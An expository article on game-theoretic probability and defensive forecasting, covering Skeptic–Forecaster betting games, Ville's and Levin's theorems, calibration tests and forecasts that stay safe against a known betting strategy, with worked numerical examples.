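# Defensive forecasting and game-theoretic probability against computable tests

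## Testing a forecaster by betting at its odds

Game-theoretic probability bases the mathematics of probability on a betting game. One player announces probabilities, a second bets against them at the odds they imply, and a third decides the outcome. If the bettor grows rich without ever risking more than a small initial sum, that is evidence that the probabilities were poor. Jean Ville worked out the idea in the 1930s, and Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built a general theory on it from 2001 onwards. Defensive forecasting, which grew out of that theory in 2004, turns the test into a way of making forecasts. The forecaster takes the bettor's strategy as known and picks each probability so that the strategy cannot make money.

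### The game, move by move

The simplest version concerns events with two outcomes, coded 1 and 0, such as rain and no rain. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe it as a game between Reality, Forecaster and Skeptic. Skeptic starts with capital K₀ = 1. In each round n:

1. Reality shows some data xₙ, say the morning's pressure readings.
2. Forecaster announces pₙ, the probability that the outcome will be 1.
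3. Skeptic announces a stake sₙ, which may be positive, negative or zero.
4. Reality reveals the outcome yₙ, either 0 or 1.
5. Skeptic's capital becomes Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

The stake sₙ is the number of tickets Skeptic buys, each of which costs pₙ and pays yₙ. Buying tickets (a positive stake) is a bet on rain, and selling them (a negative stake) is a bet on dry weather. If pₙ is the true chance of rain, the bet is fair, because Skeptic gains sₙ(1 − pₙ) with probability pₙ and loses sₙpₙ with probability 1 − pₙ, for an average gain of zero.

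All players see all earlier moves, and only Skeptic's moves are restricted. Each stake must lie between −Kₙ₋₁/(1 − pₙ) and Kₙ₋₁/pₙ, so that Skeptic's capital cannot fall below zero whatever the others do. Reality is whatever produces the outcomes. It need not be a person or act strategically, and the theory makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise.

Three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Forecast p | Stake s | Outcome y | Change s(y − p) | Capital afterwards |
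|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | +0.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | +1.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −3 | 1 | −0.6 | 1.8 |

In the third round Skeptic decides that 0.8 is too high and switches to betting against rain, with a stake of −3. With capital 2.4, any stake between −12 and 3 would be legal. A dry day would have doubled the capital, but it rains, and Skeptic loses 0.6. Skeptic improvises the stakes in this example. A *strategy* for Skeptic is a rule that fixes the stake in every round from the history and the current forecast. Such a rule serves as a test of the forecasts.

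### Winnings as evidence

Skeptic bets imaginary money. In *Logic of subjective probability*, Vovk (2023) treats Skeptic's capital as the degree to which the outcomes have falsified the forecasts, and borrows a scale that the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed for a related measure of evidence. Capital below 1 is no evidence against Forecaster. Capital between 1 and about 3.16, such as the 1.8 in the table, is evidence "not worth more than a bare mention". The evidence is substantial up to 10, strong up to 31.6, very strong up to 100, and decisive above that.

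The cut-offs are conventions. *Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) treats them loosely, suggesting that multiplying one's money by 5 might deserve attention, while multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. In Shafer's example, a weather forecaster decides each day, on a whim, whether to forecast rain or temperature. A critic starts with $1, never risks more than the bets have earned so far, and has $1,000 after a year or two. The critic doesn't need a rival theory of the weather or a complete betting plan made in advance. The critic may still have been lucky, and Shafer sees it as an advantage of the language of betting that nobody forgets this.

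An ordinary significance test is a special case of this betting. Testing a hypothesis at the 5% level amounts to paying $1 for a ticket that pays $20 if the outcome falls in the rejection region, which has probability 5% under the hypothesis, and nothing otherwise. Skeptic may also buy tickets with graded payoffs, so the evidence need not be all or nothing.

These multiples are meaningful because the gambler is not allowed to go bankrupt. A gambler with unlimited credit can bet 1 on a fair coin and double the bet after every loss. The first win, which is practically certain to come, leaves the gambler 1 ahead, although nothing is wrong with the coin. But ten losses in a row leave a debt of 1,023. Shafer and Vovk (2001) point out in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers* that a fixed credit limit would do no harm, since permission to borrow up to β has the same effect as starting with 1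 + β. The ratio of the final capital to the money at risk measures the strength of the evidence.

*Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting* (Shafer, 2023) spells out some bookkeeping rules. Only the final capital counts, so Skeptic can claim the 2.4 from round two only by stopping there. A critic who opens several accounts against the same forecaster must also pool them. For example, a researcher who tests twenty factors at the 5% level, bets $1 on each, and wins $20 on the last has turned $20 into $20, which is no evidence against the forecaster.

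An older betting argument about probability requires much less of a forecaster. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's odds, that together lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who pays 0.6 for a ticket on rain and 0.6 for a ticket on no rain is sure to lose 0.2. An agent can avoid this just by keeping its odds consistent with one another, but, as Vovk remarks, consistency alone establishes no connection between forecasts and reality. A forecaster who gives rain in the desert a probability of 0.99 and dry weather 0.01 is consistent, yet Skeptic can sell as many rain tickets as the rules permit and multiply the capital by 100 on the first dry day.

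### Why betting is a general form of testing

Two theorems answer the concerns that betting catches only some kinds of bad forecast and that a clever bettor could discredit a good forecaster. They apply when the forecasts come from a probability measure P, which assigns probabilities to all events concerning the whole sequence of outcomes. Forecaster's pₙ is then the conditional probability under P that yₙ = 1, given the outcomes so far. The standard way to test P is to name in advance an event of small probability and reject P if it happens. *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting* (Shafer, 2007) traces this practice to Cournot's principle. The principle, named after the nineteenth-century scholar Augustin Cournot, is that an event of very small probability, singled out beforehand, will not happen.

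The first theorem protects good forecasters. If P is true, then for any strategy of Skeptic's and any number C, the capital ever reaches C with probability at most 1/C. Every bet is fair, so the expected capital stays at 1, and it still does so if Skeptic quits on reaching C. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 cannot be C or more with probability above 1/C, because those cases alone would push the average over 1. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities therefore runs a risk of at most 1% that a given strategy ever multiplies its capital by 100, however long the game lasts. (The literature calls this bound Ville's inequality or Doob's inequality.)

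The second, Ville's theorem, is a converse to the first. For any event A with probability below ε under P, Skeptic has a strategy whose capital eventually stays above 1/ε whenever A happens. If A has probability zero, Skeptic can make the capital tend to infinity whenever A happens.

In *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009) start the proof with finitely many coin tosses, where the strategy is easy to write down. For an event A, Skeptic bets so that the capital after each toss equals the current probability of A divided by its original probability. For example, suppose A is the event that three tosses of a fair coin all come out alike, which has probability 1/4. The first toss doesn't change this probability, so Skeptic doesn't bet on it. Skeptic then bets everything on the second toss matching the first. A match raises the probability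 of A to 1/2 and the capital from 1 to 2, while a mismatch makes A impossible and reduces the capital to 0. After a match, Skeptic bets everything on the third toss matching too, and if it does, the capital reaches 4, the reciprocal of A's original probability.

Every strategy for Skeptic is a legitimate test of P, a property Vovk and colleagues call validity. Every standard test of P also has a strategy that does at least as well, which they call universality. Ville's theorem guarantees only that this strategy exists, and Shafer notes that constructing it is a separate problem. He and Vovk constructed the strategies for the classical laws of probability, of which the law of large numbers is the easiest case.

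### The law of large numbers as a strategy

In the game-theoretic strong law of large numbers, Skeptic has a strategy that never risks bankruptcy and guarantees that either the average of the differences yᵢ − pᵢ converges to zero or Skeptic's capital tends to infinity.

The strategy rests on one simple bet. Fix a small number ε, at most 1/2, and in every round stake ε times the current capital. Each round then multiplies the capital by 1 + ε(yₙ − pₙ), so that Kₙ is the product of all these factors. Suppose the capital never exceeds some number C. Taking logarithms gives

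Σ ln(1 + ε(yᵢ − pᵢ)) ≤ ln C.

Since ln(1 + t) is at least t − t² when t lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and since (yᵢ − pᵢ)² is at most 1, it follows that

ε Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) − ε²n ≤ ln C,

and, after division by εn,

(1/n) Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ (ln C)/(εn) + ε.

The first term on the right goes to zero as n grows, so in the long run either the outcomes exceed the forecasts by at most ε on average, or the capital grows without bound. Staking −ε times the capital gives the same bound on how far the forecasts exceed the outcomes on average.

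To force the average all the way to zero, Skeptic uses a *mixture of strategies*, dividing the starting capital among infinitely many strategies and running each on its own account. There are two accounts for each of ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, one betting on each side. No account can go into debt, so if one grows without bound, the total does too. The total could still fall back between ever higher peaks. To make it tend to infinity, Skeptic splits the money once more and has each part stop betting when it reaches its own target, with each target higher than the last and the targets growing without bound.

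An account can grow quickly. If Forecaster announces 0.5 every day and it rains on 70% of days, a single account with ε = 0.1 gains 5% on each wet day and loses 5% on each dry one. After 250 days its balance is about 109 times the starting amount.

Because the recipe is explicit, the strategy is *computable*, meaning that a program can carry it out. For the strategy to be *polynomial-time*, a stricter requirement, the program's running time must grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Shafer and Vovk observed in 2001 that all the strategies in their book are computable. They left open whether a winning strategy for the fair coin could compute its nth move in time bounded by a power of n.

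The usual, measure-theoretic version of the law assumes a probability measure for the whole infinite sequence, and its conclusion holds "almost surely", that is, for all sequences outside a set of measure zero. The game-theoretic version assumes no such measure, and its conclusion holds for every sequence. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, derives the usual law from the game-theoretic one. If a measure P generates the outcomes and Forecaster announces its conditional probabilities, Skeptic's capital tends to infinity with probability zero, so the average converges with probability one.

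For binary outcomes, the two approaches are close in mathematical strength. Vovk showed in a 2009 Royal Holloway working paper that, with finitely many possible outcomes, the game-theoretic laws also follow from the measure-theoretic ones, though the resulting strategies are very complex. The game gives the players more freedom, since Reality may look at Skeptic's bets before choosing an outcome, and Forecaster may set the probabilities in any way.

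Prices in a betting market, for example, can serve as Forecaster's probabilities. Shafer and Vovk imagine that the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade contracts on election results, will price a Democratic victory before every US presidential election forever. Either a bettor can become infinitely rich there while risking only $1, or the average price approaches the frequency with which Democrats win. The claim that nobody will become infinitely rich is a hypothesis about the market, not a mathematical result. The example ignores transaction costs and the indivisibility of the cent.

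Agreement on average is a weak requirement. If a forecaster announces 0.9 on dry days and 0.1 on an equal number of rainy days, the differences between forecasts and outcomes average to zero, even though the forecasts are absurd. The natural stronger requirement is *calibration*, which means that events given probability p should happen about a fraction p of the time. Skeptic can test for this with the same kind of bet, placed only when the forecast is near a chosen value. But Vovk and colleagues caution that calibration is far from sufficient for good forecasts, since a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring the data x. Shafer therefore adds *resolution*, which requires the same agreement among rounds with similar data.

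### From von Mises to a free Forecaster

Ville introduced his gambler in response to Richard von Mises, who proposed in 1919 to base probability on individual random sequences, which he called collectives. Bienvenu and colleagues give his two axioms. The frequency of 1s must converge to a limit, and it must converge to the same limit in any subsequence that a gambler could select using only earlier outcomes. The second axiom excludes 101010…, because a gambler who bets only on every other trial is sure to win. In the 1930s Abraham Wald proved that collectives exist for any countable list of selection rules, and in 1940 Alonzo Church suggested admitting exactly the computable rules.

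Von Mises's gambler chooses only when to bet. Ville also let the gambler vary the amount and the side. He showed that for any countable list of selection rules, there is a collective in which the frequency of 1s approaches 1/2 from above and never drops below it. A fair coin produces such a sequence with probability zero, because its frequency should keep crossing 1/2. A single betting strategy can exclude all such sequences, which no countable list of selection rules can do.

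The objection persuaded neither Wald nor von Mises. Wald complained that critics who had faulted collectives for excluding some sequences now faulted them for not excluding enough, and von Mises admitted that he did not understand Ville's theory. Ville's term for the gambler's capital process, *martingale*, survived because the American mathematician Joseph Doob adopted it and made martingales a central tool of measure-theoretic probability. By the 1950s, the use of betting to define randomness had been largely forgotten.

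Shafer and Vovk took up this idea again in their 2001 book, *Probability and Finance*, but changed how the odds are set. Ville's odds came from a probability measure fixed at the start, which determines the forecast after every possible history. In the book, Forecaster is a player who sets the odds as play proceeds and never has to say what they would have been had earlier outcomes differed. Shafer and Vovk rewrote the theory in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (2019), after fifteen years of further research, and included new methods of prediction and testing. Vovk's *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) added a law of large numbers for forecasts made several steps ahead.

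The change also removed an unstated restriction. A forecaster who reads probabilities off a fixed measure ignores the bettor, but in the game Forecaster may watch Skeptic and respond. Vovk points out that this freedom makes defensive forecasting possible.

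## How a forecaster defeats a bettor whose strategy it knows

A strategy for Skeptic sets a stake based on the history and the current forecast. The history is already fixed when Forecaster is about to speak, so the strategy is then a function S(p), the number of tickets Skeptic will buy if Forecaster announces p. A forecaster who knows this function can look for a value of p at which Skeptic cannot profit. In 2005 Vovk and colleagues proved that such a p always exists if S is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast changes the stake only slightly.

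### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a modified game, in which Skeptic moves before Forecaster and announces a whole function instead of a number. In each round n:

1. Reality shows some data xₙ.
2. Skeptic announces a continuous function Sₙ, which gives a stake for every forecast from 0 to 1.
3. Forecaster announces pₙ.
4. Reality reveals the outcome yₙ, either 0 or 1.
5. Skeptic's capital becomes Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + Sₙ(pₙ)(yₙ − pₙ).

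Skeptic may also go into debt in this game, which only makes Forecaster's task harder. The theorem is that Forecaster has a strategy that ensures K₀ ≥ K₁ ≥ K₂ ≥ …, whatever Skeptic and Reality do.

The proof deals with one round at a time. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function on an interval is positive everywhere, negative everywhere, or zero somewhere.

- If Sₙ is zero at some p, Forecaster announces that p. Skeptic buys nothing, and the capital stays the same.
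- If Sₙ is positive everywhere, Skeptic will buy tickets at any price, and Forecaster announces 1. Each ticket then costs 1 and pays at most 1, so Skeptic breaks even if the event happens and loses Sₙ(1) if it does not.
- If Sₙ is negative everywhere, Skeptic will sell tickets at any price, and Forecaster announces 0. Skeptic receives nothing for the tickets and must pay out on them if the event happens.

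Skeptic cannot gain in any of these cases, which completes the proof. Vovk and colleagues call the result "very simple". It is still used in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026), which builds an algorithm around the same three cases, under the name "root rule".

For example, if S(p) = 0.6 − p, Skeptic behaves like someone who thinks the event has probability 0.6, buying tickets that cost less than 0.6 and selling tickets that cost more.

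| Forecast p | Stake 0.6 − p | Change in capital if y = 1 | Change in capital if y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.21 | −0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.04 | +0.16 |

Only the forecast 0.6 is safe. At any other forecast strictly between 0 and 1, Skeptic's stake is not zero, so one of the two outcomes makes money for Skeptic. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are also unsafe against this strategy, since Skeptic would buy at a price of 0 and sell at a price of 1.

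Some stake functions leave Forecaster a choice. If S(p) = p − 0.5, Skeptic buys tickets when they cost more than 0.5 and sells them when they cost less, so the forecasts 0, 0.5 and 1 are all safe. The original rule gives 0.5. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) uses a rule that checks the end points first. It gives 1 if S(1) is at least zero, gives 0 if S(0) is at most zero, and searches for a zero of S only if neither holds. In this example it would give 1, and Skeptic would lose 0.5 if the event didn't happen. Both rules satisfy the theorem, although the original expresses complete ignorance about an event that the other treats as certain.

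### The order of moves

Forecaster has the advantage because Skeptic must announce a betting rule before Forecaster announces the forecast p. The rule is a function of p, so Skeptic's stake can still depend on the forecast, but Skeptic cannot change the rule after hearing p. Forecaster does not need to know Skeptic's plans for later rounds, so Skeptic can revise them freely.

Without this advance notice, Skeptic and Reality could ruin Forecaster together. Whenever the forecast is below 0.5, Skeptic buys a ticket and Reality makes the event happen. Otherwise Skeptic sells a ticket and Reality prevents the event. Skeptic then gains at least 0.5 in every round. (Announcing this particular rule in advance would not help Forecaster, because the stake jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through zero, and the theorem excludes such jumps.)

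The proof assumes nothing about Reality. It covers both possible outcomes, so it holds whether the outcome comes from a coin, the weather or an opponent who has read the forecast and the stake function. It also doesn't require the future to resemble the past or the game to last a long time.

Since Skeptic's capital never rises above 1, this test never yields any evidence against the forecasts. Vovk (2007) stresses in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* that Skeptic detects no disagreement at all, not even a minor one. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities cannot guarantee this. Suppose the true probability in the example above is 0.3. If Forecaster announces it, Skeptic gains 0.21 with probability 0.3 and loses 0.09 with probability 0.7. The bet is fair, but a long run of luck for Skeptic would look like evidence against a perfect forecaster. The wrong forecast of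 0.6 carries no such risk, so when the bettor's rule is known, the safest forecast can be far from the most accurate one.

### More than two outcomes

Suppose tomorrow may bring sun, rain or snow. A forecast is then three probabilities that add up to 1. It corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent a 100% chance of sun, of rain and of snow. Skeptic buys a ticket with a separate payoff for each kind of weather and pays the average of those payoffs, weighted by the forecast probabilities.

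For instance, suppose Skeptic sets the payoffs for sun, rain and snow by subtracting Forecaster's probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If Forecaster announces 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the ticket pays 0.3 for sun, nothing for rain and −0.3 for snow. Its price is −0.09, so Skeptic receives 0.09 for taking it. Overall, Skeptic gains 0.39 if it is sunny and 0.09 if it rains, and loses 0.21 if it snows. If Forecaster instead announces 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, every payoff is zero.

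The safe forecast is obvious in this example, but the intermediate value theorem no longer guarantees that one exists. The theorem works for two outcomes because the stake is a single number, which has to pass through zero to change sign. With three outcomes, Skeptic's bet has two independent parts, such as a bet on sun against snow and a bet on rain against snow. Each part may be zero along a different curve in the triangle, so a proof must show that a single forecast protects against both.

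A theorem about coverings lets Forecaster defeat Skeptic. Following a proof that goes back to Leonid Levin, Vovk writes S(ω, p) for Skeptic's gain when the forecast is p and the outcome is ω, and makes two assumptions. First, the average of S(ω, p) over outcomes, weighted by p, is at most zero, so no bet favours Skeptic at Forecaster's own odds. Second, S is lower semicontinuous in p, which is weaker than continuity because Skeptic's gain may drop suddenly at a particular forecast, though it may not jump up there.

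F(sun) is the set of forecasts at which Skeptic would not gain if the day were sunny, and F(rain) and F(snow) are defined the same way. Forecaster needs a forecast that belongs to all three sets.

- At the corner for certain sun, Skeptic's average gain is simply the gain in sun. It is at most zero, so this corner belongs to F(sun).
- On the edge between sun and rain, the forecast gives snow no probability. If Skeptic gained in both sun and rain, the average gain would be positive, which the first assumption rules out. So every point of the edge belongs to F(sun) or F(rain).
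- By the same reasoning, every point of the triangle belongs to at least one of the three sets.

The second assumption makes the three sets closed, meaning that each contains its own boundary. In 1929 Bronisław Knaster, Kazimierz Kuratowski and Stefan Mazurkiewicz proved that closed sets covering a triangle in this pattern must have a point in common. Forecaster announces such a point.

With two outcomes, the triangle becomes the segment from 0 to 1. Two closed sets cover it, each containing one end, and they must share a point because a segment cannot be split into two disjoint, nonempty closed sets. This is a form of the intermediate value theorem. The covering theorem also holds for four or more outcomes, with a higher-dimensional figure in place of the triangle.

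### Levin's lemma and Takemura's version

Levin found the principle in 1976, almost thirty years before the binary theorem, while studying what it means for an individual sequence to be random. He considered a single forecast P for an entire outcome ω, which may be an infinite sequence of zeros and ones. A test gives each pair of outcome and forecast a nonnegative score t(ω, P), and a high score counts as evidence against the forecast. The test must be lower semicontinuous, and its average score under P must be at most 1. The probability under P of a score of C or more is therefore at most 1/C, and the same bound holds for the capital of a Skeptic who starts with 1.

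Levin's lemma states that for any such test there is a forecast P for which t(ω, P) ≤ 1 for every outcome ω. Vovk, in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, proves it with a minimax theorem. Let φ(Q, P) be the average score when the forecast is P and the outcomes really come from Q. If Forecaster knew Q, the problem would be easy, since announcing P = Q keeps the average score at or below 1. Forecaster, however, has to choose P first. A minimax theorem by the mathematician Ky Fan allows this change of order. It applies because φ is linear in Q and lower semicontinuous in P, and it provides one forecast P* that satisfies

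φ(Q, P*) ≤ sup φ(P, P) ≤ 1 for every Q,

where the supremum runs over all forecasts P. In particular, Q may put all its probability on a single outcome ω, and then the inequality becomes t(ω, P*) ≤ 1.

The lemma also requires the space of outcomes to be compact, which roughly means that outcomes cannot run off to infinity. *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space* (Gács, 2005) gives an example where the lemma fails without compactness. Let the outcome be any natural number, and let the score of x be the largest k for which the forecast puts more than 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of its probability on numbers below x. A score of k or more then has probability below 2⁻ᵏ, so the average score is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, as the definition of a test requires. But under any forecast, the probability of the numbers below x approaches 1 as x grows, so some outcomes get arbitrarily high scores.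 Adding "infinity" as a possible outcome makes the space compact, and the lemma holds again.

Levin stated his result in a footnote. Canel (2026), in *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond*, notes that Levin largely omitted the details and that later authors supplied them. Gács used Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial fact about labelled triangles, while Adam Day and Joseph Miller used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Levin was most interested in a universal test, which combines all tests of a certain kind. For that test, his result gives a neutral measure, a probability measure that the test never rejects, but no program can compute this measure.

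Applying Levin's lemma directly to the forecasting game would mean treating the whole sequence of data and outcomes as a single ω. Vovk objects that finding a suitable measure might take a lot of computation. This approach would also require Forecaster to assign probabilities to the data, even though in the game the data may come from anywhere and may depend on earlier outcomes.

Akimichi Takemura's 2004 version avoids both problems by working round by round. After seeing the data, Skeptic announces a lower semicontinuous function that gives the gain for every outcome and forecast. The function's average under any forecast is at most zero. Forecaster can then always keep Skeptic's capital from rising. The proof is the same as for Levin's lemma, with 0 in place of 1. Vovk says that Sham Kakade and Dean Foster also rediscovered the idea in a 2004 paper on calibration.

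### Forecasting quantities instead of probabilities

The same method works for forecasts of temperatures, averages or variances. In *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues let the outcome be a point y in a bounded region of a space that may have many dimensions. Forecaster announces a point f, Skeptic chooses a stake vector s, and Skeptic gains the inner product s · (y − f). Each coordinate of f is the price of a ticket that pays the corresponding coordinate of y.

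Forecaster must choose forecasts in the convex hull of the possible outcomes, the smallest convex region that contains them all, because Skeptic can be certain of winning against any forecast outside it. For example, if Forecaster gives an event a "probability" of 1.2, Skeptic can sell tickets for 1.2 that pay at most 1, earning at least 0.2 on each.

Binary forecasts fit this scheme, and so do forecasts with several outcomes, if sun, rain and snow are represented by the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). When the forecasts are a mean m and a variance v, Skeptic bets on both y − m and (y − m)² − v. The second expression is not linear in the forecasts, but the game becomes linear if the outcome is written as the pair (y, y²) and the forecast as the pair (m, v + m²). A forecast with a negative variance then lies outside the convex hull of the possible outcomes, and Skeptic can punish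 it in the same way as the probability of 1.2.

If Skeptic's stake S(f) is a continuous function of the forecast f, there is always a safe forecast. At a safe forecast, either S(f) = 0, or f lies on the boundary of the permitted region and S(f) points straight out of it, so that no outcome lies in the direction Skeptic is betting on. To prove this, Vovk and colleagues map each forecast f to the permitted point nearest f + S(f). Adding S(f) raises the price of every ticket Skeptic wants to buy and lowers the price of every ticket Skeptic wants to sell. The map is continuous, so by a fixed-point theorem it leaves some forecast unchanged. At that forecast, S(f) must be zero unless the forecast lies on the boundary, where S(f) may also point straight out. For binary forecasts, these possibilities are the three cases of the original proof.

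The argument shows that a safe forecast exists but gives no method for finding it. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, point out that finding a single safe forecast in many dimensions is intractable in general. It becomes tractable if Forecaster may draw the forecast at random and only the average gain has to stay at or below zero.

### How little a weak test demands

The theorem protects Forecaster against one given strategy, so the quality of the forecasts depends on how demanding that strategy is. The simplest strategy for the law of large numbers stakes a fixed fraction ε of the current capital in every round. It tests only whether the outcomes exceed the forecasts on average. Because the stake is always positive, Forecaster announces 1 every time. The outcomes then never exceed the forecasts, but the forecasts are useless for prediction.

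Testing both sides of the average hardly helps Skeptic, who now splits the capital between an account that bets on the event and one that bets against it. The combined stake depends on which account has more money but not on the current forecast, so Forecaster can still succeed using only the forecasts 0 and 1. For very small ε, Vovk and colleagues find that the defensive rule is to announce 1 if the total of past outcomes exceeds the total of past forecasts, 0 if it is smaller, and either if the totals are equal. The two totals never differ by more than 1.

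Perdomo and Recht analyse this rule as a bookkeeping method. Let Eₙ be the sum of the errors yᵢ − pᵢ over the first n rounds. Then

Eₙ² = Eₙ₋₁² + 2Eₙ₋₁(yₙ − pₙ) + (yₙ − pₙ)².

The middle term is the gain of a Skeptic who stakes 2Eₙ₋₁, and Forecaster can keep it at or below zero. The last term is at most 1, so Eₙ² grows by at most 1 each round and is at most n after n rounds. After T rounds, the average forecast therefore differs from the average outcome by at most 1/√T.

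The actual error is even smaller. Suppose Forecaster announces 0 in the first round and whenever the error sum is zero. After the first round the error sum is y₁, which is 0 or 1. If it is 0, Forecaster announces 0, and the next error sum is y₂. If it is 1, Forecaster announces 1, and the next error sum is 1 + y₂ − 1, which is again y₂. The error sum therefore always equals the latest outcome, and Forecaster always repeats the last bit. After T rounds the average error is y_T/T, which is at most 1/T. No forecaster can guarantee an error below 1/(2T), so this is within a factor of 2 of the best possible guarantee.

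But suppose wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one. Repeating the last bit then gives a forecast of 0 on every wet day and 1 on every dry day, which is as wrong as possible every time. The two-account Skeptic does not detect the errors and loses money. With ε = 0.1, each pair of days multiplies its capital by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so after 200 days it has about 0.37 of its starting capital.

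### How a richer test forces better forecasts

Skeptic can push Forecaster towards forecasts other than 0 and 1 only if the stake depends on the forecast. A test of calibration does this with a chosen value p* and a continuous weight I(p) that equals 1 at p* and falls to zero a short distance away. Skeptic stakes εI(p) times the current capital, and so bets only when the forecast is close to p*. With p* = 0 and ε = 0.1, this Skeptic would buy tickets at a price of 0 on every wet day of the alternating weather and win each time. After 200 days of repeated bits, the capital would have grown almost 14,000-fold.

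To test calibration everywhere, Vovk and colleagues combine such bets into a mixture of strategies that covers all values of p* and both directions. Suppose there are ten weights and therefore twenty accounts, each with a twentieth of the capital. As long as the weights are continuous, so is the combined stake, and Forecaster can keep the total from rising above 1. No account can then grow more than twentyfold. By the same calculation as for the law of large numbers, the average error among forecasts near p* is at most

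(ln 20)/(εN) + ε

in either direction, where N is the sum of the weights I(pᵢ), roughly the number of forecasts near p*. With ε = 0.05 and N = 1,200, for example, the bound is 0.1.

Repeating the last bit fails this test, but a constant forecast of 0.5 passes it because half of all days are wet. Vovk uses this constant forecast as an example of one that is calibrated but poor. To test for resolution too, Skeptic can let the weight depend on the data as well as on the forecast. If the data include whether the day is odd or even, Skeptic can keep one set of accounts for odd days and another for even days. Against a constant forecast of 0.5, Skeptic would then get rich from the account that buys tickets on odd days.

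Perdomo and Recht generalise their bookkeeping method in the same spirit. They describe each round by a list of features Φ(x, p), which are numbers computed from the data and the forecast, and keep a separate error sum for each feature. For the current round, the stake function is

S(p) = Φ(xₙ, p) · Σ Φ(xᵢ, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ),

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds. However many features there are, S(p) is a single number, so the rule for two outcomes still applies. If the list Φ never has a length above M, the vector of average errors has a length of at most M/√T after T rounds.

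With a single feature that always equals 1, this is the two-sided test of the average. With one feature that marks odd days and another that marks even days, Forecaster keeps separate records for odd and even days and repeats the outcome from two days earlier. In the alternating weather, this makes every forecast after the first correct. The theorem and the forecasting rule are unchanged, and the improvement comes entirely from including the relevant pattern in the test.

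A suitable pair of tests can even guarantee accuracy relative to a set of competitors. Noarov and Roth start from a class of simple predictors and rescale outcomes and forecasts so that they run from −1 to 1. One test checks whether the forecast errors correlate with any of the simple predictors, and the other whether they correlate with the forecasts themselves. Write σ for the outcome, μ for the forecast and f for a competing forecast made by adding up multiples of the simple predictors. In every round,

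(σ − μ)² − (σ − f)² ≤ 2(σ − μ)f − 2(σ − μ)μ.

The left side is the amount by which Forecaster's squared error exceeds the competitor's. Summed over all rounds, the first term on the right is small if Forecaster passes the first test, and the second is small if it passes the second. Therefore, if the multiples stay within a fixed limit, Forecaster's average squared error on every sequence of outcomes exceeds that of the best such combination by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T. But if none of these combinations predicts well, Forecaster can predict just as poorly and still satisfy the bound.

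## Continuous strategies and randomized forecasts

Forecaster's guarantee holds only if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in Skeptic's stake. This matters most when outcomes react to forecasts, because Reality can then see which side of a jump in the stake the forecast falls on and choose the outcome that pays Skeptic. Forecaster can respond by requiring Skeptic to use a continuous strategy, or by drawing each forecast at random and keeping the draw secret until Reality has chosen.

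### Outcomes that contradict every forecast

In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated for every sequence of outcomes. In Dawid's construction, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The observed frequency is therefore 1 among forecasts below 0.5 and 0 among the rest, so every forecast differs from the frequency in its group by at least 0.5. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace the argument back at least to Hilary Putnam in 1963.

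Reality does not need to be told the forecasts. Foster and Hart (2018) point out in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* that anyone who knows a deterministic rule can compute its next forecast before choosing the outcome. The construction can therefore also be used against every forecaster that is a computer program.

As in the earlier example of Skeptic and Reality working together, Skeptic gains at least 0.5 per ticket by buying when the forecast is below 0.5 and selling otherwise. If the stake is K/2 when buying and −K/2 when selling, where K is the current capital, the capital grows by a factor of at least 1.25 every round. After 20 rounds it has grown about 87-fold, which is very strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale. Vovk and Shafer choose larger stakes that exactly double the capital every round. Knowing the rule does not help Forecaster, because the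 stake is never zero.

### Replacing the jump with a ramp

Now let the stake fall linearly from K/2 at 0.49 to −K/2 at 0.51. The rule is unchanged outside this range, but it is continuous, and the stake is zero at 0.5. If Forecaster announces 0.5, Skeptic gains nothing, whichever outcome Reality chooses.

This is a weak test, however. Dawid's Reality answers every forecast of 0.5 with a 0, so Forecaster could go on giving a probability of 0.5 to an event that never happens. To rule this out, suppose Skeptic puts only half the starting capital into the ramp strategy and a quarter into each of the two accounts that test the average, with ε = 0.1. Defensive forecasting against the combined strategy then starts like this:

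| Round | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4999 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5000 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4999 | 1 |

After the first round, the account that sells tickets has more money than the account that buys them, so together they sell more tickets than they buy. Forecaster has to choose a forecast slightly below 0.5, where the ramp account buys just enough tickets to offset the difference. Reality then makes the event happen, and the two accounts again have almost equal amounts of money. The forecasts stay within about 0.0001 of 0.5, and the event happens in every second round. Foster and Hart use a similar pattern, with forecasts of 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days.

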